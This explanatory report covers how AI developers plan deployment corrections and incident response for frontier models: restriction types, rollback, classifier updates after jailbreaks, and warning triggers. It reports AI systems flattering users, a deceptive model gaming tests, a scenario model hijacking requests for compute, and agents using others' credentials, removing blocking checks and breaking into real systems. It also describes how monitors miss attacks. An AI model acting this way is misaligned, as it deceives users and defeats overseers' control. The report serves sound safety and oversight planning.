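# Deployment corrections and incident response plans for frontier AI models

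## What deployment corrections are and why developers plan for them

A deployment correction is a restriction that an AI developer places on a model already in use because the model, or what people do with it, has turned out to be dangerous. It can range from closing one customer's account to withdrawing the model from everyone. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) named the practice in *Deployment corrections*, which they wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They took much of their method from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for break-ins that their defences fail to stop.

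Their proposal concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. O'Brien and colleagues use a narrower definition, which also requires good reason to believe that the model could pose severe risks to public safety. Their definition would require a planner to settle how dangerous a model is before knowing whether the plan covers it, a problem which a definition based on capability alone avoids.

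A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's consent. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Customers send requests and receive answers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software call the model. An incident response plan is a written document in which the developer decides in advance what triggers a response, who makes decisions, what staff do and whom they notify. Its playbooks give the steps for particular kinds of incident, such as a new way around the model's safeguards.

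### Why testing before release is not enough

O'Brien and colleagues argue that testing before release is not enough on its own, because tests miss some dangers in the model as released and because a released model can become more dangerous later. They still think such testing deserves the attention it gets, since good engineering removes hazards at the design stage.

Tests miss dangers for several reasons. Methods for assessing models were immature in 2023, and a general-purpose model has more uses than any team can test. Some dangers appear only when the model interacts with other software, other models or people determined to misuse it, and some take time to develop. O'Brien and colleagues also raise the more speculative possibility that a deceptive model could infer that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

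Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example of a danger that its developer failed to prepare for. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day a group of users had got it to post abusive messages. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" (statement reproduced in Durusau, 2016, *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?*).

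A model can also become more dangerous after release because someone connects it to new tools. O'Brien and colleagues give an invented example. After a long period of safe use, a developer raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Some customers have been experimenting with software that runs the model in a loop, so that it sets itself tasks and carries them out. The old limit stopped these agents a few minutes into each hour, but with the higher limit they work. Start-ups package them for ordinary customers, and journalists soon discover that someone has used them to destabilise a small country's government. The underlying model is the same one the developer tested. This was conjecture in 2023, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real espionage campaign that misused the company's models. Anthropic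 first noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September 2025.

New ways of using a model can also raise its abilities, with little computing. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much an attacker with a small computing budget could improve an AI hacking agent. Using eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip (or the equivalent spread over several), they raised the agent's performance on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, by more than 40% relative to its starting score, without outside help. Puzzles are easier to score than real break-ins, so the figure does not translate directly into damage. Still, a developer's test result describes the model as the developer used it, and an attacker may get more out of it.

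Updates are the remaining route. In a well-documented case from April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version came to be released. Among other changes, the company had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched based on the user data.

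O'Brien and colleagues worry about catastrophe, by which they mean something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An abusive chatbot and a flattering one fall far short of that. The two cases show that competent companies miss problems in testing and learn of them from the public, but they don't show how often a missed problem would be catastrophic. The argument for planning therefore rests on the size of the possible harm and on planning being much less burdensome than improvising.

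### The developer must still control access

A deployment correction works only if the developer can still decide who uses the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude models whose weights are public, such as BLOOM and Llama 2, because nobody can enforce restrictions on a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

Meta learned this with Galactica, a language model for science trained on data including 48 million papers. Meta took down the public demonstration on 17 November 2022, after an outcry over answers that sounded plausible but were false. However, anyone could still use the model's code, as The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* pointed out at the time. Meta made researchers fill in a form to get access to its next model, Llama. Even so, within about a week of the release in February 2023, someone had posted a download link for the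 weights on the message board 4chan, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

Theft has the same effect as publication. An attacker may copy the weights or reconstruct a model from its answers. O'Brien and colleagues say a model could also copy itself to other machines. They note that ARC Evals, a testing organisation, tested GPT-4 and Claude for this ability and found that neither appeared to have it, although both could complete many of the component tasks.

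The exclusion does not cleanly separate hosted models from the rest. If a business partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer needs a contract that requires the partner to carry out the developer's corrections. Most large-scale use of AI runs in cloud companies' data centres, so these companies could sometimes identify who is running a dangerous public model and shut it down, even though the original developer cannot. They could do little about copies running on private machines.

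A leaked model can also endanger a hosted one. In another of the 2023 scenarios, users of a leaked model find prompts that defeat the filters on a competitor's stronger, hosted model, and the competitor has to withdraw it. So even a developer with perfect control over its own weights would need to watch what other people's models make possible.

### The four stages and where they come from

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages. They show how the stages connect through a running example, the threat of a user designing a dangerous pathogen.

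In **preparation**, the developer works out how such misuse could happen, what evidence of it would call for action, and what that action would be. One suggested response is to call an emergency meeting and return all customers to the previous generation of the model, except for an allowlist of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, who keep the current one. The developer also names the response team, gives each member a role, trains staff on the plan, and agrees on a substitute with the customers whom an interruption would harm most.

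During **monitoring and analysis**, staff and software track how people use the model, and the developer repeats some of the dangerous-capability tests on updated versions. The developer also collects reports from users, outside researchers and the press. When an alert fires, someone must determine whether it is a real incident, a false alarm or an approved exercise. The developer then uses the findings to update its assessment of possible threats.

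**Execution** begins once staff have confirmed a serious incident. They alert the relevant authorities, judge the severity, and start containment and remediation, which are easily confused. Containment stops the incident from spreading, and closing the user's account may be enough. Remediation removes the cause, perhaps by retraining the model so that it no longer gives that kind of help. It takes longer and needs separate testing. If the user has already circulated the pathogen design, containment has failed, but the developer can still restrict access to prevent a repeat during remediation.

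The last stage, **recovery and follow-up**, covers deciding whether to restore service, notifying and compensating customers, and reviewing why earlier checks missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, and they accept that some models should never return.

O'Brien and colleagues adapted this sequence from the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012. NIST grouped recovery with containment, as part of dealing with the incident, but O'Brien and colleagues grouped it with the review afterwards. The change suits AI models because restoring service can mean releasing a model that recently proved dangerous, whereas an organisation restoring a hacked server is usually bringing back something it already trusts.

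| O'Brien and colleagues (2023) | Nearest phase in NIST's 2012 guide | Main functions in NIST's 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Monitoring and analysis | Detection and analysis | Detect |
| Execution | Containment and eradication | Respond |
| Recovery and follow-up | Recovery; post-incident activity | Recover; the "Improvement" part of Identify |

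In April 2025, NIST replaced the 2012 guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which drops the four-phase cycle and organises its guidance under the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Nelson and colleagues made the change because incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, whereas in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. They treat governing, identifying risks and protecting systems as permanent work across the whole organisation, and detection, response and recovery as incident response itself. Lessons feed into all six functions as soon as someone learns them.

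The revision also omits most of the older guide's instructions for handling incidents, because the details now change too quickly for a fixed document. Readers who want steps to follow will have to look in playbooks and NIST's online resources.

Organisations can still use the four stages, since Nelson and colleagues tell them to use whichever incident response model suits them best. The point about timing still applies to AI developers, because one that saves its lessons for a closing review may spend weeks running other AI models with the same flaw.

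NIST's definition of an incident applies less well to AI models. It covers events that jeopardise information or information systems "without lawful authority", and violations of law or of security and acceptable-use policies. A customer extracting weapons advice in breach of the terms of use would count. OpenAI's flattering update does not fit easily, because nobody broke in and users broke no rules. An AI developer needs its own definition that includes harm from a model working as released, and O'Brien and colleagues left the wording of such a definition as an open question.

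### Planning from assumed failure

Banking regulators require large banks to write recovery plans. Each plan assumes a severe loss, even if the bank considers one unlikely, and sets out what the bank would sell, cut or raise to survive. Nelson and colleagues start from a similar premise in cybersecurity when they call another incident "inevitable". For an AI developer, the premise would be that a dangerous model is already in customers' hands and that every check before release has failed. A plan that covers only prevention leaves out whether staff have the technical means to restrict the model, whether contracts allow it, and which customers would be harmed if the service stopped. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the model begins to misbehave at one in the morning, and the head of the security team has to decide on a shutdown while the chief executive is asleep. Working through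 such a case in advance exposes gaps while the developer can still fix them.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a company under competitive pressure may play down dangers before release and count on corrections to deal with them afterwards. They call prevention "the best cure", and corrections are a poor substitute for it when the harm is irreversible, as it would be once a pathogen design had spread.

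Relying on corrections is even riskier if the company will hesitate to use them. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica demonstration after three days. The withdrawals embarrassed the companies but caused little inconvenience to anyone else, because neither system had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and that Meta had never meant it as a product.

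By contrast, shutting down a model that other companies have built into their products can break those products and send customers to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths. In 2023 they expected dependence on these models to grow as more people adopted them and put them to more sensitive uses. By the time of the flattering update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI kept the service running and restored the earlier version of the model, and even that took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

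Outright withdrawal still happens, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. But the more disruptive a withdrawal would be, the longer a developer is likely to wait for certainty before ordering it. O'Brien and colleagues propose a range of narrower restrictions partly so that developers will be willing to act on a suspicion.

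## Choosing a response, from closing one account to withdrawing the model

O'Brien and colleagues propose five kinds of restriction. A developer can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what it can do for them or what they use it for, or shut the model down. It can also combine these restrictions. For example, outside auditors might keep access to the full model and the right to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), while other customers get a narrower version that they cannot fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues do not rate the restrictions by speed or cost, but both depend largely on how developers host their models.

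| Family | Examples | How fast it acts | Whom it hurts | How easily undone | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Closing accounts; serving only an allowlist | Minutes, once staff know whom to block | The blocked user, or everyone off the list | Easily | New or stolen accounts |
| Frequency | Caps on prompts, users or applications | Minutes | Heavy users | Easily | Misuse that needs few requests |
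| Capabilities or features | Filtering answers; turning off fine-tuning; retraining | Minutes for a switch, hours or days for a new filter, longer for retraining | Customers who need the feature, or whose harmless requests the filter blocks | Easily, if the developer kept the earlier version | The ability usually stays in the model |
| Use cases | Banning high-stakes applications; cutting access to tools | Minutes for tools; slowly for a ban that relies on customers to obey | Customers in the restricted field | Easily, unless they have moved elsewhere | Customers who hide their purpose |
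| Shutdown | Withdrawal; powering off; deletion | Minutes to hours | All customers and the people who rely on them | Easily for withdrawal, never for deletion | Stolen copies; other models with the same fault |

### Limits on users and on frequency

An account ban is the narrowest correction. The developer disables a customer's login or API key, other customers notice nothing, and staff can reopen the account if they made a mistake. Finding the right account can be difficult. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but O'Brien and colleagues note that people who reach a model through another company's product are harder to identify. Unless that company checks who its users are and shares the information, the developer may have to choose between cutting off the whole product and letting the abuser keep using it.

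In September 2025, Anthropic noticed an espionage campaign known as GTG-1002. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the break-ins succeeded. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. Anthropic also updated its detection systems and added classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block dangerous ones.

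The bans left Claude Code available to programmers who had nothing to do with the campaign. But they came too late for the organisations the attackers had already broken into, and anyone able to run an operation of this size can probably open more accounts. The new classifiers partly address the second problem, because they can flag the same conduct from any account.

If a developer cannot tell attackers from ordinary customers, it can cut off everyone except the vetted users on an allowlist. This takes minutes if the list already exists, but vetting people during an emergency would take far longer. Attackers may also hack an allowlisted customer's account. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about the leaked model, the company considers keeping access open to allowlisted customers but withdraws the model from everyone because of this risk.

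Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes some precautions against such theft. It covers the company's defences against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers that block this material, but it sets security requirements for them, monitors their use and pays outside firms to look for leaked API keys.

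Frequency limits cap how many prompts customers may send, how many calls the model may make to other software, or how many users or applications the developer will serve. Hosted services commonly meter requests already, so developers can quickly change a cap and reverse the change. Caps slow any misuse that needs many requests, such as mass phishing, and Tech Policy Press (2024) points out that this gives developers time to investigate. Caps don't stop someone who needs only one good answer, and people can get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts.

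### Limits on capabilities and on uses

The developer can limit some capabilities by changing settings. It can shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), end conversations after a set number of prompts, turn off fine-tuning, or stop the model from setting itself new goals. These limits affect some customers more than others. For example, a shorter context window would badly affect a law firm that feeds the model long contracts, while a customer who asks short questions might not notice.

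A filter takes longer if staff have to build it first, and retraining the model to remove a dangerous ability usually takes longer still. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the common method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, may therefore still draw out those answers.

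Limits on use cases are hard to enforce because a developer often cannot see what customers are doing with the model. A ban on using it in self-driving cars, for example, works only if customers obey it or the developer catches those who don't, so O'Brien and colleagues say it requires checks on who the customers are. Cutting the model's access to tools such as a web browser is easier to enforce, at least where the connection runs through the developer's servers. A developer could also replace the general model with narrower versions trained for particular applications, but it would need to have prepared them in advance.

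If a developer restricts cybersecurity uses without knowing who its users are, it blocks honest security testers hired by clients as well as criminals, because both can make the same request. In its 2026 account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) among the activities it expects to block until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

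### Shutdown

A developer that withdraws a model from all customers can restore access later. O'Brien and colleagues list three further measures. Powering off disconnects the machines that host the model. Decommissioning irreversibly deletes the model and its associated data, or physically destroys the equipment. A moratorium keeps the model off the market until an independent reviewer approves its return. Deletion seems hard to justify in the first days of an incident, because investigators need to study the model.

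Shutdown hurts every customer, even those with a fallback ready, but staff can order it before they understand the cause. Where time allows, restricting access in steps is useful because the effects of a partial restriction can show staff what is wrong. In one of the 2023 scenarios, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' requests. An automatic rule cuts off all but the allowlisted customers, who still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. Staff examine those answers, find that they all concern biological data, and confirm with a few customers that nobody sent such requests. They conclude that someone has hacked the service, and shut it down completely.

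### Matching a restriction to a threat

The 2023 scenario about a raised usage limit shows how a developer might choose a partial restriction. After the higher limit makes AI agents practical, journalists link agents running on the company's model to the campaign against a small country's government. A worldwide network of agents is also found to be collecting trade secrets about US computer chips through hacking, targeted phishing and data analysis, and nobody knows who is prompting them.

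The company's security team learns of this from the press. The team's manager takes the matter to the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting. The company already has a playbook for users who stretch a model's abilities in dangerous ways. The team brings back the old limit on prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers who use the model for narrow, safety-critical purposes, such as emergency services and energy companies. It notifies customers by email and through the API portal, and contacts safety-critical customers who were missing from the list to discuss other systems. It also informs relevant agencies and industry partners of the incident. Over several months, the company identifies the people responsible, adds further restrictions and tracking, and then lifts the limit.

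O'Brien and colleagues do not explain why the team chose this restriction over the others, but the facts of the scenario suggest reasons:

- Account bans would need names, and the company has none for the chip thieves.
- A filter would struggle because each request in a long chain may look harmless, such as a request to summarise a document or draft an email.
- The developer could forbid the model from setting itself goals, but these agents run in a loop that the customers' own software controls. All the developer sees is a rapid stream of prompts.
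- Going back to an earlier model might not help, since the model had not changed when the trouble began.
- Shutdown would stop the agents, and would also cut off the emergency services.

Only the usage limit had changed, and the company had a long record of safe use under the old setting, which is more evidence than most emergency measures have.

The restored limit still gives each agent a few minutes of work per hour, and people with many accounts can add those minutes together. The start-ups that built agents under the higher limit may also have learned to make them work with fewer prompts, which would make the restored limit less safe than it was before. A developer that relies on a limit for several months should watch for many new accounts running just below it and have a stricter measure ready, such as serving only the allowlist.

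A different kind of threat calls for a different mix of responses. Tech Policy Press describes a hostile group using a model to attack essential services. In that case, the developer would first ban the attackers if it could identify them, and would otherwise serve only vetted users. In the meantime, it could also limit how often people use the model and restrict the model's ability to act on its own. This mix hurts far more customers than the restored usage limit did, but an attack on essential services is already under way.

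### Returning to an earlier version of the model

Rollback means replacing the current version of a model, or its instructions, with an earlier one. The taxonomy does not list it separately. O'Brien and colleagues mention it under shutdown, because a developer that pulls the current model may put its predecessor back in service. Rollback leaves customers with a working product, so a developer can order it on weaker evidence than a withdrawal, provided the developer has met three conditions beforehand.

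A developer can return to an earlier version of a model only if it has kept that version ready to run. This requires the stored weights, the software that runs them, the settings and instructions that went with that version, and enough chips to carry all the traffic. If the developer has since reassigned the chips or changed the software, staff will have to rebuild part of the service during the emergency.

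The earlier version must also lack the fault. That is likely if the trouble began with an update, and much less likely if the danger comes from an ability the model has had for a long time. In the scenario about unrelated answers, the model turns out to have been taking over other users' requests to gain computing power. The company refuses to replace it with any earlier model until it knows whether those models can do the same. A developer in this position needs a test that exposes the fault, which it can run on the old version before switching. It should also check what else the old version lacks, because a rollback removes repairs made since then, and jailbreaks that the newer model resisted may work again.

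Finally, the earlier version must work with customers' software. A company that has built a product on the newer model may have tailored its prompts to that model, or may send documents too long for the older one. Its software may also rely on an answer format that only the newer version produces reliably, or on tools that the older version cannot use. A rollback would disrupt such a product. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the format of requests and answers stable between versions, and by letting major customers test their products against the fallback version before an incident occurs.

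By its own account, OpenAI began releasing a flattering update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Users were also complaining widely, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began rolling back the update on Monday 28 April. It published a first statement late on 29 April and a fuller review on 2 May. Users had the flattering version for roughly three to five days, depending on when they received the update and when they lost it.

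Conditions for a rollback were unusually good because the update had introduced the fault and the previous version had been serving ChatGPT's users only days before. The switch still took about 24 hours. It would probably take longer for a developer whose last safe version is a year old.

OpenAI's review shows that the company had more warning than the testers' remark that the model felt slightly off. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In the review, OpenAI calls its decision to launch despite the testers' impressions "the wrong call".

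OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when it could not measure them well, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates. Most of these changes concern prevention. The review gives no level of complaints or measured sycophancy at which the company would order another rollback, so a future team would again have to judge when the evidence was sufficient.

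### Changing the model's instructions

A developer usually gives a chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the software adds to every conversation. Changing this text needs no retraining and no spare copy of the model, so OpenAI could change it on the Sunday night, before the slower rollback, to reduce much of the harm quickly. But an instruction not to flatter is only a partial remedy, because the tendency remains in the weights and may still affect responses. The change also reaches only products whose instructions the developer writes, and companies that use a model through the API often write their own.

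Sometimes the instructions given to a model cause the incident. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that day. In an apology on 12 July, it blamed an update that had restored old instructions and was live for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok, among other things, to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause, and it removed the old instructions.

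If xAI's own explanation is right, rolling back the model would have been the wrong correction, because an earlier version might well have behaved just as badly under the same instructions. xAI still had to switch off a feature first, because finding the faulty text took time. A dated record of every change to the instructions would shorten that search and give staff an earlier text to restore, so they wouldn't have to write and test new wording during an incident.

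### Updating a classifier after a new jailbreak

Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can change one without changing the other. When rolling back a model, the developer should therefore usually restore the old model but keep the newest classifier, which blocks jailbreaks that nobody knew about when the old model was current. It would first need to check that the two work together.

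The quickest way to change a classifier is to adjust how suspicious a request must look before it is blocked, which requires no new training. Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. Widening the margin blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models. A developer can widen the margin within an hour if necessary, and narrow it again once it has trained a better classifier.

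Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well such training could block a whole class of jailbreaks after a developer had seen one example. They did this because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. They had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each of six kinds of jailbreak, then used these and harmless requests to adapt the defences of three models, GPT-4o and two smaller ones. Afterwards they attacked the models with new jailbreaks of the same six kinds and with altered versions not used in the adaptation.

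Retraining the classifier worked best of the five methods tested. After one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. Across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the classifier learned only from the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it had the full set of imitations. Another method, in which a language model wrote rules for matching suspicious text, did well against familiar attacks but clearly worse against altered ones.

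Retraining only slightly increased how often the classifier refused harmless requests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the increase was probably small partly because they trained and tested on harmless requests from the same public collection. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which in practice is often the harder task.

The experiments used models from 2024 and attacks that were already public. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a more demanding trial on about 16,000 prompts from outside testers who had tried to break its classifiers. The company trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half of the prompts and tested it on the later half, so it faced newer attacks than those it had trained on. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of requests wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced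 biology questions. Anthropic believed that adding harmless biology material to the training data would lower this rate.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but putting it into service could take days. A developer that wants to respond faster would therefore gain much more from speeding up release than from speeding up training. In its own plan, Anthropic said that such adjustments could often be done in one to ten days, but it allowed weeks or months for attacks that exposed a basic weakness and called for a new kind of defence.

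Later research has moved from the laboratory into commercial use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a system that reached its best performance against new kinds of jailbreak after a median of two training updates, though the hardest kind took 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Sangfor uses to update a classifier it sells to businesses. When Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat, the system writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, discards the least useful and retrains the classifier. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Staff had needed 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps, and staff took over the other after the system failed twice.

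The updates helped the classifier catch more harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones. The original caught 43% of harmful requests about gambling, and the updated version caught 99%. The original also blocked 67% of harmless requests written in the style of one new type of jailbreak, and the update reduced that to below 2%.

Sangfor's system releases a new version of its classifier only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, on a measure that counts both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests, and loses no more than five points on any earlier threat. Each round retrains the same base model on all the examples kept so far, instead of adding to the last version. Staff can discard a bad update and return to the previous classifier, with none of the update's changes carried over. The system would then be exposed again to the threat the update was meant to stop, so staff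 would need another restriction in the meantime.

These results come from the vendor, Sangfor, where two of the co-authors work and the lead author did the research as an intern. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the results provide little evidence about misuse spread over a long conversation. The threats were mostly ordinary ones for a commercial filter, far from weapons development. The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before a threat was noticed, which can be longer. When Ming and colleagues ran *AdaptiveGuard* on the same threats, it came fairly close to their own system on most of the jailbreaks. But it never adapted to two new categories of harmful request, because their wording looked ordinary and did not trigger its detector for unusual inputs.

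Even with a fast update, the jailbreak works for some time. In 2025, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak covering most questions in a weapons field would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It judged its safeguards sufficient partly because the experts it consulted thought a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon. It accepted that the safeguards were weaker against anyone who needed only a little help. Peng and colleagues similarly warn that rapid updating may be inadequate where a single answer can do serious harm. The developer would then have to turn off the dangerous feature, or restrict the model to vetted users, while it trains the new classifier.

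## Setting the indicators and triggers that start a response

A developer that has prepared its restrictions must also decide when to use them. Staff watch indicators, which are quantities or reports that may point to danger, such as the number of requests about nerve agents that a classifier blocks each day. A trigger is an event, or a value of an indicator, that starts a pre-arranged step. Without triggers, staff have to argue over how much evidence is enough to act while the harm continues.

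### From a threat to a first action

O'Brien and colleagues start with a threat model, an account of how a particular catastrophe could come about. They want it to trace the catastrophe back to specific weaknesses, such as a disloyal employee or a way around the login system, and to give a remedy for each. In their pathogen example, the threat is that the model makes biological weapons easier to design and puts them within reach of more people. Either of two discoveries would set off the emergency meeting and the retreat to an older model:

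- Someone has demonstrably used the model to design a new and dangerous pathogen.
- Someone has used it to design a harmless biological agent, drawing on abilities similar to those that pathogen design would require.

The restriction would last until the developer closed the loophole or removed the ability. O'Brien and colleagues add that one threat may need several triggers, including the model's level of ability in fields such as virology.

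The trigger about harmless agents is valuable because it can fire before anyone has designed a weapon. But as written, it would also fire whenever a gene-therapy laboratory used the model to design a harmless virus that carries a gene into a patient's cells. The word "demonstrable" also does not specify who has to be convinced, or by what evidence.

A developer could make the example workable by tying it to what staff can observe. The indicator might be a classifier flagging unvetted customers' conversations about altering viruses. After one flag, the software would withhold the answer. If a second check agreed, the developer would put the account on hold. If an on-call biologist then confirmed that the answers gave real help towards a weapon, the developer would hold the emergency meeting. A jump in the model's virology score after an update would need a different first action, such as a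 stricter filter until experts had examined the result.

### What each source of warning misses

Classifiers usually give the fastest warning because they can scan a request as it arrives and stop the answer before the customer sees it. They miss harms they weren't trained to recognise, and a classifier that checks each request separately also misses attacks whose individual steps look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials across sessions.

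Staff or software can expose such an operation by looking at how an account's requests fit together over days or weeks. The warning therefore comes only after several requests. An attacker can delay it further by spreading the work over many accounts or by using the model through another company's product.

This kind of analysis also requires stored conversations, but many business customers ask for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of their prompts and answers. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that in June 2026 Anthropic announced it would keep all customer data from its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable families, for 30 days to help it spot new kinds of cyberattack. The company expected the policy to be unpopular and to threaten its business if competitors did not follow. Customers did object,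 and OpenAI continued to offer zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

In November 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Customers must still keep them for 30 days. Software periodically scans the stored text for signs of a sophisticated attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds any. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations, and the customer decides how to respond to an alert.

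Alerting the customer should work well when the culprit is an employee, or an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions, because the customer wants to know. But if the customer is the attacker, the alert warns them, and Anthropic has to decide without seeing the evidence whether to restrict the account. A developer in that position could demand an explanation after a set number of alerts and suspend the account after a higher number. The problem may grow, because OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. Any checks would then have to run inside the protected system.

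A 30-day limit also restricts how far back investigators can look. If a novice needs months of help to build a weapon, as Anthropic's experts thought possible, the early conversations could be deleted before a later one triggers an alarm. A developer could keep a short record of each flag, with its date, account and subject, for longer than it keeps the conversation itself.

Repeating capability tests after release can reveal that new tools or updates have made a model more dangerous. A developer that tests every three months may learn of the change up to three months late. The hacking experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that the developer will also underestimate the danger if it tests the model without the tools attackers have since built.

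Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, that models behave better when tested. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models. They are less reliable for estimating how often a model will misbehave, which matters when setting a trigger at a fixed score.

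Some failures are too rare to show up in ordinary tests or routine traffic, so OpenAI also has AI agents search for them by changing the task and trying again. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress.

Outside researchers who have access find faults that the developer's own staff overlook. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements in autumn 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI could use their findings directly in its triggers, though an assessment takes time and covers only the systems the assessors have agreed to examine.

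User complaints and press reports usually arrive after the harm has begun, but they can reveal problems that the developer did not think to measure, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. They also miss some problems, because users seldom complain about behavior they like and people who misuse a model have good reason to keep quiet.

The victim of an incident may notice it before the developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and the review found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A developer should therefore treat a competitor's incident as a trigger and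 start its response by searching its own records. This trigger works only if the competitor has noticed the problem and told someone.

### Why most alarms are false

In this invented example, a developer handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The developer sends every flagged conversation to a second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

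| | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 9 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| After the second check | About 8 | About 100 | About 1 in 13 |

Almost everything the classifier flags is harmless, despite its apparent accuracy, because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by ten million to one. At five minutes per flag, human review of the classifier's output alone would take about 8,300 hours a day, enough work for more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. The second check would cut this to about nine hours a day.

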